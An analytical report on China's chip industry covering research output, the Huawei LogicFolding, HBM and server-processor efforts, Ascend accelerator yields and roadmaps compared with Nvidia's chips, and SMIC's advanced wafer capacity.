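*The state of global chip research*, a report by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 475,000 journal and conference papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 34 percent of them, European authors to 18 percent and American authors to 15 percent. Among the most-cited tenth of papers in each year, Chinese authors contributed to half and Americans to 22 percent.

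These shares rebut the old charge that China publishes many papers that nobody reads, but China leads because it publishes more than twice as many articles as the United States. Asia Times gives ETO's underlying totals as 160,852 Chinese articles and 71,688 American ones. China's half of the 47,500 most-cited articles is about 23,750, or 15 percent of its output. The American 22 percent is about 10,450, also 15 percent of American output. A Chinese paper was therefore about as likely as an American one to reach the top tenth. American papers still averaged more citations, 17.6 against 14.8.

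Many of the most-cited papers are about materials far from commercial use in logic chips, such as graphene and other sheets one or a few atoms thick. ETO's count leaves out patents and companies' internal research, and ETO warns that this omission matters a lot for chips because so much of the work happens in industry. The count would miss most of what TSMC knows about 2 nm production, for example. It also leaves out papers without an English title or abstract, which probably makes China's total too low.

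In the view of Zachary Arnold, the study's lead analyst, the counts arguably show "where things are headed" but do not establish Chinese leadership (Ngo, 2025, *China outpaces US in next-gen chip research dominance*). South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) likewise describes the papers as groundwork for possible leadership in the next generation of chips, while China trails in the present one.

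China also leads the United States in science as a whole, as measured by the Nature Index, which credits countries for papers in selected leading journals. In the 2026 edition, China scored 52,735 and the United States 26,006. China's score rose 22 percent in a year and America's 4 percent, according to 郭 (2026), in *中国の科学研究能力、3年連続で首位…米国との差はさらに拡大*. Some scientists quoted there think American restrictions pushed the Chinese government and universities to work together more closely. The Index covers chemistry, biology and many other fields, so it is weak evidence about chips, but it makes it hard to believe that Chinese science is weak in general.

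ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) called the belief that China copies while America innovates "misguided". That judgement holds up well for published research. Sun goes further and says that China's years of leading at ISSCC show an advantage in basic research. This is a mistake, because ISSCC mostly covers applied research and engineering. China could dominate the conference for another decade and still depend on others for the physics, chemistry and optics behind its chipmaking machines.

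### Why good results stay in the laboratory

Sun accepts that the "real contest" is over products and production capacity, and borrows the phrase "Darwinian sea" for the gap between a first production run and a large industry. Chinese scientists and foreign observers give several reasons why this gap is hard to cross.

University careers depend on papers. A professor can publish a circuit once it has worked on a test bench, and has little to gain from the years of dull work needed to make it reliable. In 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop using counts of journal papers as a direct measure of merit and to stop paying bonuses for them. In December 2025 Ouyang Zhongcan asked for better ways to reward researchers who turn results into products, which suggests that the change has not gone far enough. Conference success still brings prestige. In its announcement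 about ISSCC 2026, Southeast University noted that it ranked third among mainland universities. *ISSCC 2024 论文技术热点分析* (Yang and Wang, 2024) reviews five years of accepted papers from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and translates the main content of the 2024 papers for Chinese researchers.

Researchers also have few places to try out an idea on an advanced process. A circuit designer can send a layout to a foundry to be made, but someone with a new film or etching step has to test it on a working production line. Foundries dislike this because an unfamiliar material can contaminate production machines. The research centre imec, in Belgium, runs a line with ASML's latest scanners where chipmakers and their suppliers can test new steps together. Wu Hanming's pilot lines and proposed joint centre would do something similar in China, but without EUV. Chinese groups without access to the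 prototype in Shenzhen cannot test an EUV process on a scanner.

This shortage influences what researchers study. Je Minkyu, a professor at the Korean institute KAIST, said at the 2024 briefing that Chinese researchers try many other approaches because they cannot use advanced processes, and that this would make them more competitive in fields such as power management. China had the most papers in that field at ISSCC 2025. The choice is sensible because power chips work well on older processes and Chinese factories can make them, but it does not bring SMIC closer to 5 nm.

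Materials and parts present a different difficulty. A chemist may produce an excellent resist in the laboratory, but a factory needs every bottle to behave identically for years. The supplier can achieve this only by running thousands of wafers on a customer's scanner and finding out what went wrong. The customer, however, has little reason to lend its scanner to a supplier whose resist still causes faults. Japanese resist makers got through this stage with their customers decades ago. Sun lists materials, equipment, design software and ready-made circuit designs among the areas through which the United States still dominates the industry.

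People are probably the hardest part to replace. China has been good at recruiting scientists. It offers permanent residence, high salaries, research money and professorships with no retirement age, and Dong-A Ilbo's account of Peking University shows how quickly new professors can raise a department's output. Universities can train thousands of graduates in a few years, but process engineers learn by spending years fixing faults on a line that makes large numbers of advanced chips. Very few companies have run such a line at 7 nm or below. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, worked at two of them, TSMC and Samsung, before he led SMIC's push to 7 nm. The licence rule for US citizens and residents has made such hiring harder since 2022.

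### LogicFolding, from company laboratory to phone

Huawei's LogicFolding is the best recent example of a Chinese technique that reached customers. The Kirin 9050 Pro went on sale about four months after He Tingbo's keynote. In October, Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chips, said the 2027 Kirin chips were also ready, according to Global Times.

Huawei will present its technical paper on the chip at ISSCC on 16 February 2027, about five months after the phone went on sale. The company must have worked on the chip for years before anyone outside heard of it, so a count of papers would have missed the work for most of that time.

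LogicFolding also had advantages that a university invention lacks. The bonding method was already in commercial use. Sony had used it in camera sensors since 2016, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC builds its flash chips by bonding two wafers together. Huawei designed the circuit, and everyone who wrote the ISSCC paper works in its offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Huawei also had a foundry willing to make the circuit and sold the phone that it went into. It could accept early chips that were expensive or imperfect, because no outside customer would send them back.

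Huawei also claims to have made 381 kinds of chip on the same principles over six years, according to China Daily's *HUAWEI Presents the Tau Scaling Law* (2026). That is much weaker evidence, because none of the earlier chips used LogicFolding.

### Two memory designs still short of production

Huawei's custom HBM is at an earlier stage. unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) describes it as a research design with no production date and no published capacity, power use or yield. The design stacks five layers by bonding whole wafers together and has 4,096 data pins, twice as many as standard HBM4. More pins can carry more data at once, but total bandwidth also depends on the speed of each pin, which Huawei has not disclosed.

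Huawei badly needs its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because export controls are shrinking China's stock of foreign HBM. Yet its Ascend 960DT, an AI accelerator due in early 2027, will still rely on Samsung and SK Hynix for a considerable part of its memory, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). This suggests that Huawei's new HBM design isn't ready for volume production, since the company would otherwise have good reason to use it in the 960DT.

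Yield is one likely obstacle. Makers of ordinary HBM can test each die first and stack only the good ones, but a factory that bonds whole wafers has to accept whatever dies line up. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work and the faults fall at random, every die would work in only 59 percent of five-layer stacks, compared with 81 percent of two-layer stacks. Memory makers can repair some faults with spare cells, so the real loss may be smaller, but a process good enough for a two-layer phone chip may be far too wasteful for a five-layer memory. Bonding also requires very flat wafers and precise alignment, and each extra layer adds to the risk of error.

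A flash memory chip named Changying is at an even earlier stage. Researchers at Fudan University built it by combining a semiconductor only a few atoms thick with ordinary silicon circuits, and reported an integration yield of 94.3 percent. In March 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds much of the country's basic research, named the chip one of the ten leading Chinese scientific advances of 2025. The foundation's head, Dou Xiankang, said the ten advances showed basic research solving key technical problems at their source, according to cnyes' *2025年度「中國科學十大進展」 發布 展現基礎研究原創實力* (2026).

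The chip is impressive science and a good counterexample to the claim that Chinese laboratories only copy, but it is a small demonstration. To sell it, a manufacturer would have to cover whole 300 mm wafers with a uniform layer of the new material and beat conventional flash on price, and conventional flash gets cheaper every year. Most new memory technologies from any country fail at this point. It is too early to call Changying stalled, and its slow progress would be normal anywhere.

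### Plans, funds and early results

The Party leadership wants companies to lead more research in 2026–2030. This fits the diagnosis, since LogicFolding ended up in a phone largely because the company that invented it could also use it.

Most of the money goes to later stages. The third phase of the national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), has begun to invest in advanced processes, packaging, equipment and materials. Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen subsidise trial production of new designs and pay for research and recruitment. According to CINNO Research, a market research firm cited by Sun, investment in the chip industry, including Taiwan, was 784 billion yuan in 2025. Investment in equipment doubled and investment in materials rose by 60 percent. The government and investors are clearly serious about the missing tools and materials, but these figures do not measure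 what the spending has achieved.

The clearest results so far are in circuit design, where free prototypes led fairly directly to more papers, and in etching and deposition machines, which Chinese factories now buy in large numbers. Resists, scanners and HBM have had years of political attention but much less success. Subsidies seem to work best where a researcher or company gets quick feedback from a finished chip or from a customer who uses the machine every day.

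Process development remains expensive, and SMIC has less to spend on it than its main rival, TSMC. SMIC spent $258.4 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times, or about 8 percent of its revenue. At that rate it would spend about $1 billion a year. TSMC spent more than $6 billion in 2024, a similar share of a much larger revenue. SMIC can learn from what TSMC has already done and pays its engineers less, but unlike TSMC, it also has to find ways to work without EUV.

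Even in an optimistic article, Sun makes no promise about the most advanced processes over the next two to four years. Sun expects a stronger base in older processes in that time, and faster progress in specialised processes and system design. Sun would call the effort a success once Chinese high-end chips sell at scale in mainstream electronics and data centres and start to take profitable business from the international leaders. Huawei has come much closer to this in phones than in data centres.

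## From phone chips to servers and AI accelerators

Huawei's phone chips show that it has good designers and that SMIC can make small dies in large numbers on a 7 nm-class process. They are much weaker evidence about AI accelerators, which need bigger dies, far more power and a kind of memory that phones don't use. Huawei sells accelerators that Chinese companies want, but its main one of 2025 relied heavily on dies from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which came out in 2026, is therefore the first real test of whether Chinese factories can repeat the phone success in AI.

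### Why large dies are harder to make

A speck of dust or a broken line in the wrong place can ruin a die. If such faults fall at random across the wafer and any one of them is fatal, the share of working dies follows a simple formula:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Here e is about 2.718 and the defect density is the average number of fatal faults per square millimetre. Doubling the chip's area squares the yield, so a process that yields 70 percent at one size yields 49 percent at twice that size.

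Epoch AI applied this to Huawei, starting with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and assuming that 70 percent of the dies work. That implies about one fatal defect for every 384 mm² of wafer. An 800 mm² die, close to the largest a scanner can print, would then have two fatal defects on average, and only 12 percent of such dies would have none. At the same defect density, 35 percent of 400 mm² dies, the size used in the Ascend 950, would have no fatal defects, as would 18 percent of 665 mm² dies, the size used in the older 910C.

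The 70 percent is an assumption, and the results for large dies depend heavily on it.

| Die area | If 50% of phone dies work | If 70% work | If 90% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 2% | 12% | 54% |

Huawei could run a healthy phone business at the yields in any of these columns, because even a 50 percent yield gives more than 200 working phone dies per wafer. We therefore can't tell from its phone sales whether SMIC can make large dies affordably. Also, the Kirin 9020 is made on SMIC's N+2 process, while Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950 uses the newer N+3, and new processes usually start with more defects.

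Reuters reported in November 2024 that about 20 percent of 910C chips worked, and the Financial Times put the figure close to 40 percent in February 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called the yields of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes poor, partly because dies like the Ascend's are so large. If the press figures refer to 665 mm² dies, the formula gives equivalent yields of 72 and 83 percent for a die the size of the Kirin 9020. Epoch AI's assumption is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little low for 2025. But news reports rarely explain whether a yield refers to dies or to finished packages, or whether it includes dies with some parts switched off.

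### How chipmakers rescue faulty dies

An AI chip repeats the same computing core dozens of times, so a factory can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. Nvidia designed the H100 with 144 groups of cores and sells it with at most 132 of them active. Without that margin, it would have to throw away many more of these 814 mm² dies.

Suppose repeated cores fill three quarters of a die, and Huawei can sell the die with up to two faults in those cores. A fault in the remaining quarter, which holds parts such as the memory connections, still makes the die unusable. At Epoch AI's defect density, the share of usable 400 mm² dies rises from 35 to 74 percent, and the share of usable 800 mm² dies from 12 to 47 percent. These assumptions are only an example, but they show that the simple formula exaggerates the disadvantage of large dies. Real faults also tend to cluster, which helps large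 dies because several faults then ruin one die instead of several.

Disabling defective cores reduces a chip's performance. Phone chips offer fewer opportunities to do this because they have only a few cores of each type, but they also need it less.

### Power, memory and packaging

A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while the first card with an Ascend 950 draws about 600 W. Even allowing for the card's memory and other parts, its logic dies produce several times as much heat per square millimetre as a phone chip. A phone can slow down when it gets warm, usually without its owner noticing, but thousands of accelerators training a model need to run at full speed for weeks. The buyer also pays for the electricity and cooling, so N+3's weak energy efficiency is a bigger problem in a data centre than in a phone.

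AI accelerators also need different memory from phones. According to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, phones with the Kirin 9030 Pro carry Samsung LPDDR5X memory, and some also carry memory from the Chinese company CXMT. LPDDR is cheap and uses little power, but in a phone it typically moves about 70 GB a second. The more capable version of the Ascend 950 needs 4,000 GB a second. Only HBM easily reaches that speed beside a chip of this size, and CXMT has far less experience making it.

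The parts then have to go into one package. TrendForce reports that industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75 percent of 910C processors survived advanced packaging. At that rate and the 18 percent die yield from the formula, a factory would have to make about 15 dies of 665 mm² for each finished 910C. With 400 mm² dies, it would need seven or eight. Salvaging faulty dies would lower both numbers.

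Some of the work on phone chips carries over to AI accelerators, which can use the same process. Every wafer of Kirin chips gives SMIC's engineers practice in finding faults. The economist Liu Gang said in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) that two years of improvement in Chinese fabrication had helped Huawei with its AI chips as well as its other high-end processors. But phone chips and accelerators also compete for wafers. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave Ascend only a small share of its advanced capacity in 2025, because small phone dies made better business sense while yields were poor.

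### Chinese server processors

Server processors run databases, websites and other software in data centres, and they prepare data and send it to AI chips. They are easier to make than accelerators because designers can split them into several modestly sized dies and they use ordinary memory modules instead of HBM. US rules still allow Chinese companies outside the Entity List to buy most Intel and AMD server processors.

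#### Kunpeng

Huawei's Kunpeng 920, released in 2019, had up to 64 cores and was made on TSMC's 7 nm process. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made its successor, the Kunpeng 930, on a 5 nm process, and that Huawei obtained it in spite of the controls. They took this as a sign that the rules for screening TSMC's customers were too weak. But the use of 5 nm doesn't prove that the controls were breached, because TSMC could legally make 5 nm chips for Huawei until September 2020. Either way, the Kunpeng 930 is not evidence that Chinese factories such as SMIC's can make a modern server processor.

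Huawei scheduled its next model, the Kunpeng 950, for early 2026. Xu Zhijun announced it in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), with either 96 or 192 cores, each able to run two tasks at once. He did not say which manufacturing process it would use. AMD had been selling a 192-core processor, made on TSMC's 3 nm process, since late 2024. Xu promised at least 256 cores for early 2028, a number AMD planned to reach in 2026. By core count, Huawei is about one to two years behind AMD.

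Core counts overstate Huawei's performance, though, because a server with many slow cores can be slower than one with fewer, faster cores. The 2028 generation will also include a 96-core model whose cores are meant to be at least 50 percent faster than today's. Xu recommended it for databases and for controlling AI chips, where the speed of each core matters most. Independent tests of the Kunpeng 950 against current Intel and AMD processors would be much more useful than the manufacturers' specifications.

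Huawei sells Kunpeng servers to banks that want to replace old mainframes and Oracle database machines. Xu claimed a 2.9-fold performance gain for Huawei's own database on a system of up to 32 Kunpeng 950 processors. Huawei also uses Kunpeng processors in its AI systems, which at full size have one Kunpeng for every four Ascend chips. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) reports more than 7,200 partners in the Kunpeng ecosystem and over 20 million installations of openEuler, the server operating system Huawei created. However, openEuler also runs on Intel and AMD processors, so the installation figure is not a count of Kunpeng servers.

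#### Hygon and Loongson

In 2016 AMD licensed its first Zen processor design to a joint venture with Hygon's parent, and Hygon's first chips closely resembled AMD's own. After the United States put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, AMD stopped providing newer designs, so Hygon had to develop the old one itself. Its chips still use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors, so a bank or telecoms company can usually keep its existing software. This gives Hygon an advantage over Huawei, whose chips use the Arm instruction set. Hygon does not name the foundry that makes its current processors, so they can't be counted as a success for SMIC without a teardown.

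Loongson is the most independent of the three in design. It created its own instruction set, LoongArch, which avoids foreign licences but requires programmers to adapt or translate their software. In June 2025 it launched a server family built from 16-core dies, with up to 64 cores in one package, reportedly on a 12 nm-class process. Loongson compared a 32-core version with an Intel processor from 2021, so even the company's own comparison puts the new chip four years behind Intel.

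All three have a partly protected market. Chinese procurement rules from December 2023 steer government offices away from Intel and AMD towards a list of approved Chinese processors. State-owned banks and telecoms companies are under similar pressure. These buyers' orders show that Chinese processors are good enough for office systems and many databases, but would be stronger evidence of quality if the buyers had a free choice.

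### The Ascend 910C and its foreign dies

Huawei launched its first large AI chip, the TSMC-made Ascend 910, in 2019. It nearly lost the Ascend line a year later, when TSMC stopped supplying it. Fang Xingdong, a Zhejiang University professor who wrote a book about Ascend, recalled in HK01's *台積電斷供逼華為另闢戰線 昇騰950突圍* that outsiders thought the line had no future, since a better design was useless without a factory to make it. Fang admires the project and says the early chips performed as well as foreign ones of the time, but his account of the crisis matches what is known about the supply cut.

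The 910B followed with one logic die and 64 GB of HBM. The 910C put two such dies in one package with 128 GB, which doubled the computing power without a better manufacturing process. According to Xu, a system of 384 chips delivers up to 300 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second), or about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. That is 79 percent of the H100's rated performance at the same 16-bit precision (FP16).

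In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had opened several samples, concluded that TSMC made the logic dies, and found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, a generation older than the HBM3 in Nvidia's H100.

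This is strong evidence about the chips TechInsights opened, but it does not prove that every 910C is the same. Patel and colleagues counted dies from both TSMC and SMIC in Huawei's production, and thought SMIC could make large numbers of dies by the end of 2025.

The TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way in 2024, in breach of the export controls. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo that October, after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a 910B. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List and told foundries to do stricter checks on customers ordering advanced chips.

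Patel and colleagues put Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies at more than 2.9 million, while CSIS's sources put it at over 2 million. The larger number fits the $500 million bill quite well. If TSMC charged about $10,000 a wafer, Huawei received some 50,000 wafers with room for about 80 dies each, or 4 million dies in total. About 70 percent of those would have to work to reach 2.9 million, which is a plausible yield for TSMC on a process that was then six years old.

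Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by mid-2026. Until then, Huawei could sell far more accelerators than SMIC's yields would have allowed. The 910C therefore shows that Huawei can design and assemble AI accelerators, but it is only limited evidence of China's ability to fabricate the chips for them.

### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

The 950 also has two computing dies, but each measures about 400 mm² instead of 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* noted in September 2025 that Huawei had not named the foundry, so the link to SMIC and N+3 is an inference, though few other foundries are candidates.

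The choice looks sensible under the yield formula. At the defect density Epoch AI uses, a wafer gives about 50 working dies of 400 mm², enough for 25 processors before packaging losses, but only 14 working dies of 665 mm², enough for seven. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

McGuire took the 950's lower processing power as a sign that SMIC was struggling to match TSMC. He is probably right, because a foundry with excellent yields would have let Huawei keep the larger dies. But a weaker chip can still be the better product for a company that wants to make as many chips as possible.

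Besides having smaller dies, the 950 can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (FP8 and FP4), which the 910C does not support. Fewer bits make each number less precise but save memory and speed up the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB of memory in FP16 and 35 GB in FP4. Huawei also used some of the die for circuits that let programmers write code in a style closer to Nvidia's. These circuits do not add to the chip's headline performance, which may explain why the 950 does only slightly more arithmetic per square millimetre than the 910C on Epoch AI's scale.

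#### Two versions with different memory

Huawei sells the same pair of dies with two kinds of memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that needs a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one piece at a time, a stage called decode. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece.

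The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems. It has 128 GB of memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT is for decode and training models, and has 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0 memory, with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT for the last quarter of that year.

Xu described both memories as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the computing dies for HBM, and its bandwidth is half that of the 910C. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the LPDDR used in phones, which CXMT can already make in quantity. If so, the phone industry has helped Huawei's accelerators by giving China a large supply of cheap memory that Huawei could design a chip around.

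The 950PR went on sale roughly on time, but the first card had lower specifications than those announced for the chip. According to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026), the Atlas 350 card offers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 instead of 2, 112 GB of memory instead of 128, and 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 1.6. Both memory figures are seven eighths of the originals, which would be consistent with Huawei disabling one of eight memory sections. The lower computing speed could come from disabled cores or a slower clock. Huawei may have chosen a cheaper specification, but selling partly disabled chips would be the normal way to get more sellable products from a difficult manufacturing process.

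### How the 950 compares with Nvidia's chips

Except for the prices, these figures are manufacturers' on-paper specifications. They exclude the speedup Nvidia sometimes advertises for skipping zeros in the data, which can double a figure. That speedup is why Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists 4 PFLOPS in FP8 for the H200, even though the H200 has the same computing die as the H100.

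| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First available | early 2026 | late 2026 (planned) | 2022 | 2025 |
| FP8 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 1 | 1 | 2 | about 4.5 |
| FP4 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 2 | 2 | not supported | 13.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 80 | about 280 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Price | – | $20,000 (assumed) | $25,000–30,000 (rough estimate) | about $40,000 |

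In FP8 arithmetic, the 950 has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In FP4, the B300 has almost seven times the computing power of the 950. The 950DT does much better on memory, with more capacity and slightly more bandwidth than the H100, but it has half the bandwidth of the B300.

Price narrows the difference further if Epoch AI's figure of $20,000 for the 950DT is right. A B300 at $40,000 would then offer 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price, however. If the 950DT sold for $10,000, the B300's advantage in arithmetic per dollar would shrink to 1.7 times, and if it sold for $30,000, the advantage would grow to about five times. Compared with an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, the 950DT would offer less FP8 arithmetic per dollar but clearly more bandwidth. List prices matter less in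 China than elsewhere, because few Chinese buyers can get a B300 for $40,000.

Huawei prefers to compare the 950PR with the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to meet the export rules. Zhang Dixuan, who heads Huawei's Ascend business, said the 950PR was about 2.8 times as fast as the H20 in FP4, according to CNews. But the H20 belongs to a generation without FP4 hardware, so the claim must compare different kinds of calculation. The H20's memory is nearly three times as fast as the Atlas 350's, which gives customers who mainly need decode good reason to choose it, though those who mainly need prefill could well prefer Huawei's card.

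The 950PR is at least a real product that outsiders have begun to test. Shan and Patel (2026) benchmarked its arithmetic and memory in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* in October 2026. Three weeks earlier, the AI company DeepSeek had released Ascend support for six of its software tools, which it probably would not have done for a chip that existed only in presentations. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

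### The roadmap after September 2026

Huawei revised its plans at its annual conference on 17 September 2026. The next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will come out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter, one quarter early. David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised a new generation every year after that.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the specifications, which are all Huawei's targets.

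| Chip | Planned for | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

The biggest change in performance is in FP4. In 2025 Xu promised 4 PFLOPS for the 960 and 8 for the 970, but the new figures are 8 for the 960PR and 14 for the 970. The 970's FP8 target has fallen from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6. Huawei seems to be giving more of the die to low-precision arithmetic, which is most useful for running finished models. Training will benefit less because it still depends largely on FP8 and more precise formats. The 970 would have 1.8 times the computing power of the 960PR in FP8 and 1.75 times in FP4, short of the continued doubling that Wang described.

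Several forecasts used the old roadmap. Epoch AI expected the gap between one Nvidia chip and one Huawei chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio between the 35 PFLOPS of Nvidia's Rubin and the 2 PFLOPS of the Ascend 950. The same calculation gives just under nine times for the 960DT and just over four for the 960PR. Epoch AI also expected the 970 to be the first Ascend close to Nvidia's B200, at the end of 2028. The 960PR should now come close to the B200 in FP4 in the third quarter of 2027. McGuire's comparison from December 2025 also uses the old dates.

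The forecast that Huawei will stay three to four years behind is better supported. The 960DT will only match the H100 in FP8, more than four years after Nvidia first shipped the H100. Even the preliminary targets for the 980 in 2029 are below what Nvidia promised for Rubin in 2026. Huawei is much closer on memory bandwidth, where the 960DT should exceed the B300 little more than a year after the B300's release, although Rubin will have at least twice as much.

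With the earlier date, the 950DT was due only one quarter before its successor, the 960DT. Huawei reports good results from tests of the 950DT and expects many Chinese developers to begin training models on it in 2027, so replacing it almost at once would be odd. The 960DT will probably start in small numbers and sell alongside the 950DT.

The 960DT will not ease the memory shortage either. It has twice the FP8 performance of a 950DT but needs twice as many gigabytes of HBM, so a given supply of HBM supports the same total computing power with either chip.

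## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined rated computing power will be less than 4 percent of that of the chips Nvidia ships in the same year. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds back Huawei's more capable models. SMIC seems to have enough advanced wafers for Huawei, but smaller designers have to compete for the rest.

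### SMIC's advanced wafers

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that SMIC's factories would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of that year. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by then, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

Huawei's AI chips need far fewer than 45,000 wafers a month. If SMIC's yields match Epoch AI's assumption and three quarters of processors survive packaging, a wafer gives about 19 Ascend 950s or five 910Cs. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would then take just under 12,000 wafers a month. Its phones would take roughly another 9,000, based on its claim of 100 million Kirin devices since 2023. The total is less than half of 45,000. But if yields were half as high, Huawei would need about 42,000 wafers a month, so the argument depends on yield as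 much as on capacity.

Huawei may also have started 2026 with spare dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on orders from TSMC.

The capacity forecast can't be checked against the 2026 reports, because SMIC publishes only its total capacity. In the second quarter this was 1.1 million wafers a month, counted as 8-inch wafers, or about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. The forecast of 60,000 would be about an eighth of this. SMIC added 8,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity during the quarter, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026), but this figure includes both old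 and new processes. At that pace, about half of the year's new capacity would have to be for advanced chips to add the 15,000 wafers a month that the forecast requires.

SMIC's record sales are poor evidence of how many AI accelerators it makes. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, said the rise in shipments came mainly from AI-related demand for chips other than CPUs and GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* mentions power-management chips and parts for optical links, which factories can make on much older processes. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the third quarter.

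Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Patel and colleagues compared wafers with memory, and both accounts can be right if Huawei gets its wafers first. SMIC's factories were running at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, and Zhao said the company could not fully meet demand, so a small designer may well fail to get wafers while Huawei has dies but not enough memory for them.

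New factories could ease the competition. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cited reports that a group of factories, which they believe Huawei owns and runs, could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is no public sign that this has happened. In August 2026, The Standard and Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic. Hua Hong, the second-largest foundry, was therefore not yet a significant alternative, and its existing lines were full. Huawei could be running an advanced line in secret, but the many designers queuing at SMIC suggest that little of that line's output reaches other companies.

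### How memory makers build HBM

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers. The factory etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to carry signals and power between dies. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds down the back until the wafer is about 50 micrometres thick, thinner than a sheet of paper. It then cuts out the dies, stacks eight or 12 of them on a base die and joins each to the next with tiny solder bumps.

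DRAM dies for HBM are larger than ordinary ones and have to meet stricter requirements, so fewer pass the first tests. The thin dies that pass can still crack, warp, bond badly or suffer heat damage during stacking. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35 percent of the dies for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 pass the first tests and that 70 percent of those survive stacking. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25 percent.

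Taller stacks have lower yields. If every layer carries the same risk of failure, a process that completes 70 percent of eight-layer stacks would complete only 59 percent of 12-layer stacks. Even the leading suppliers have trouble with cracks and heat in 12-layer HBM4.

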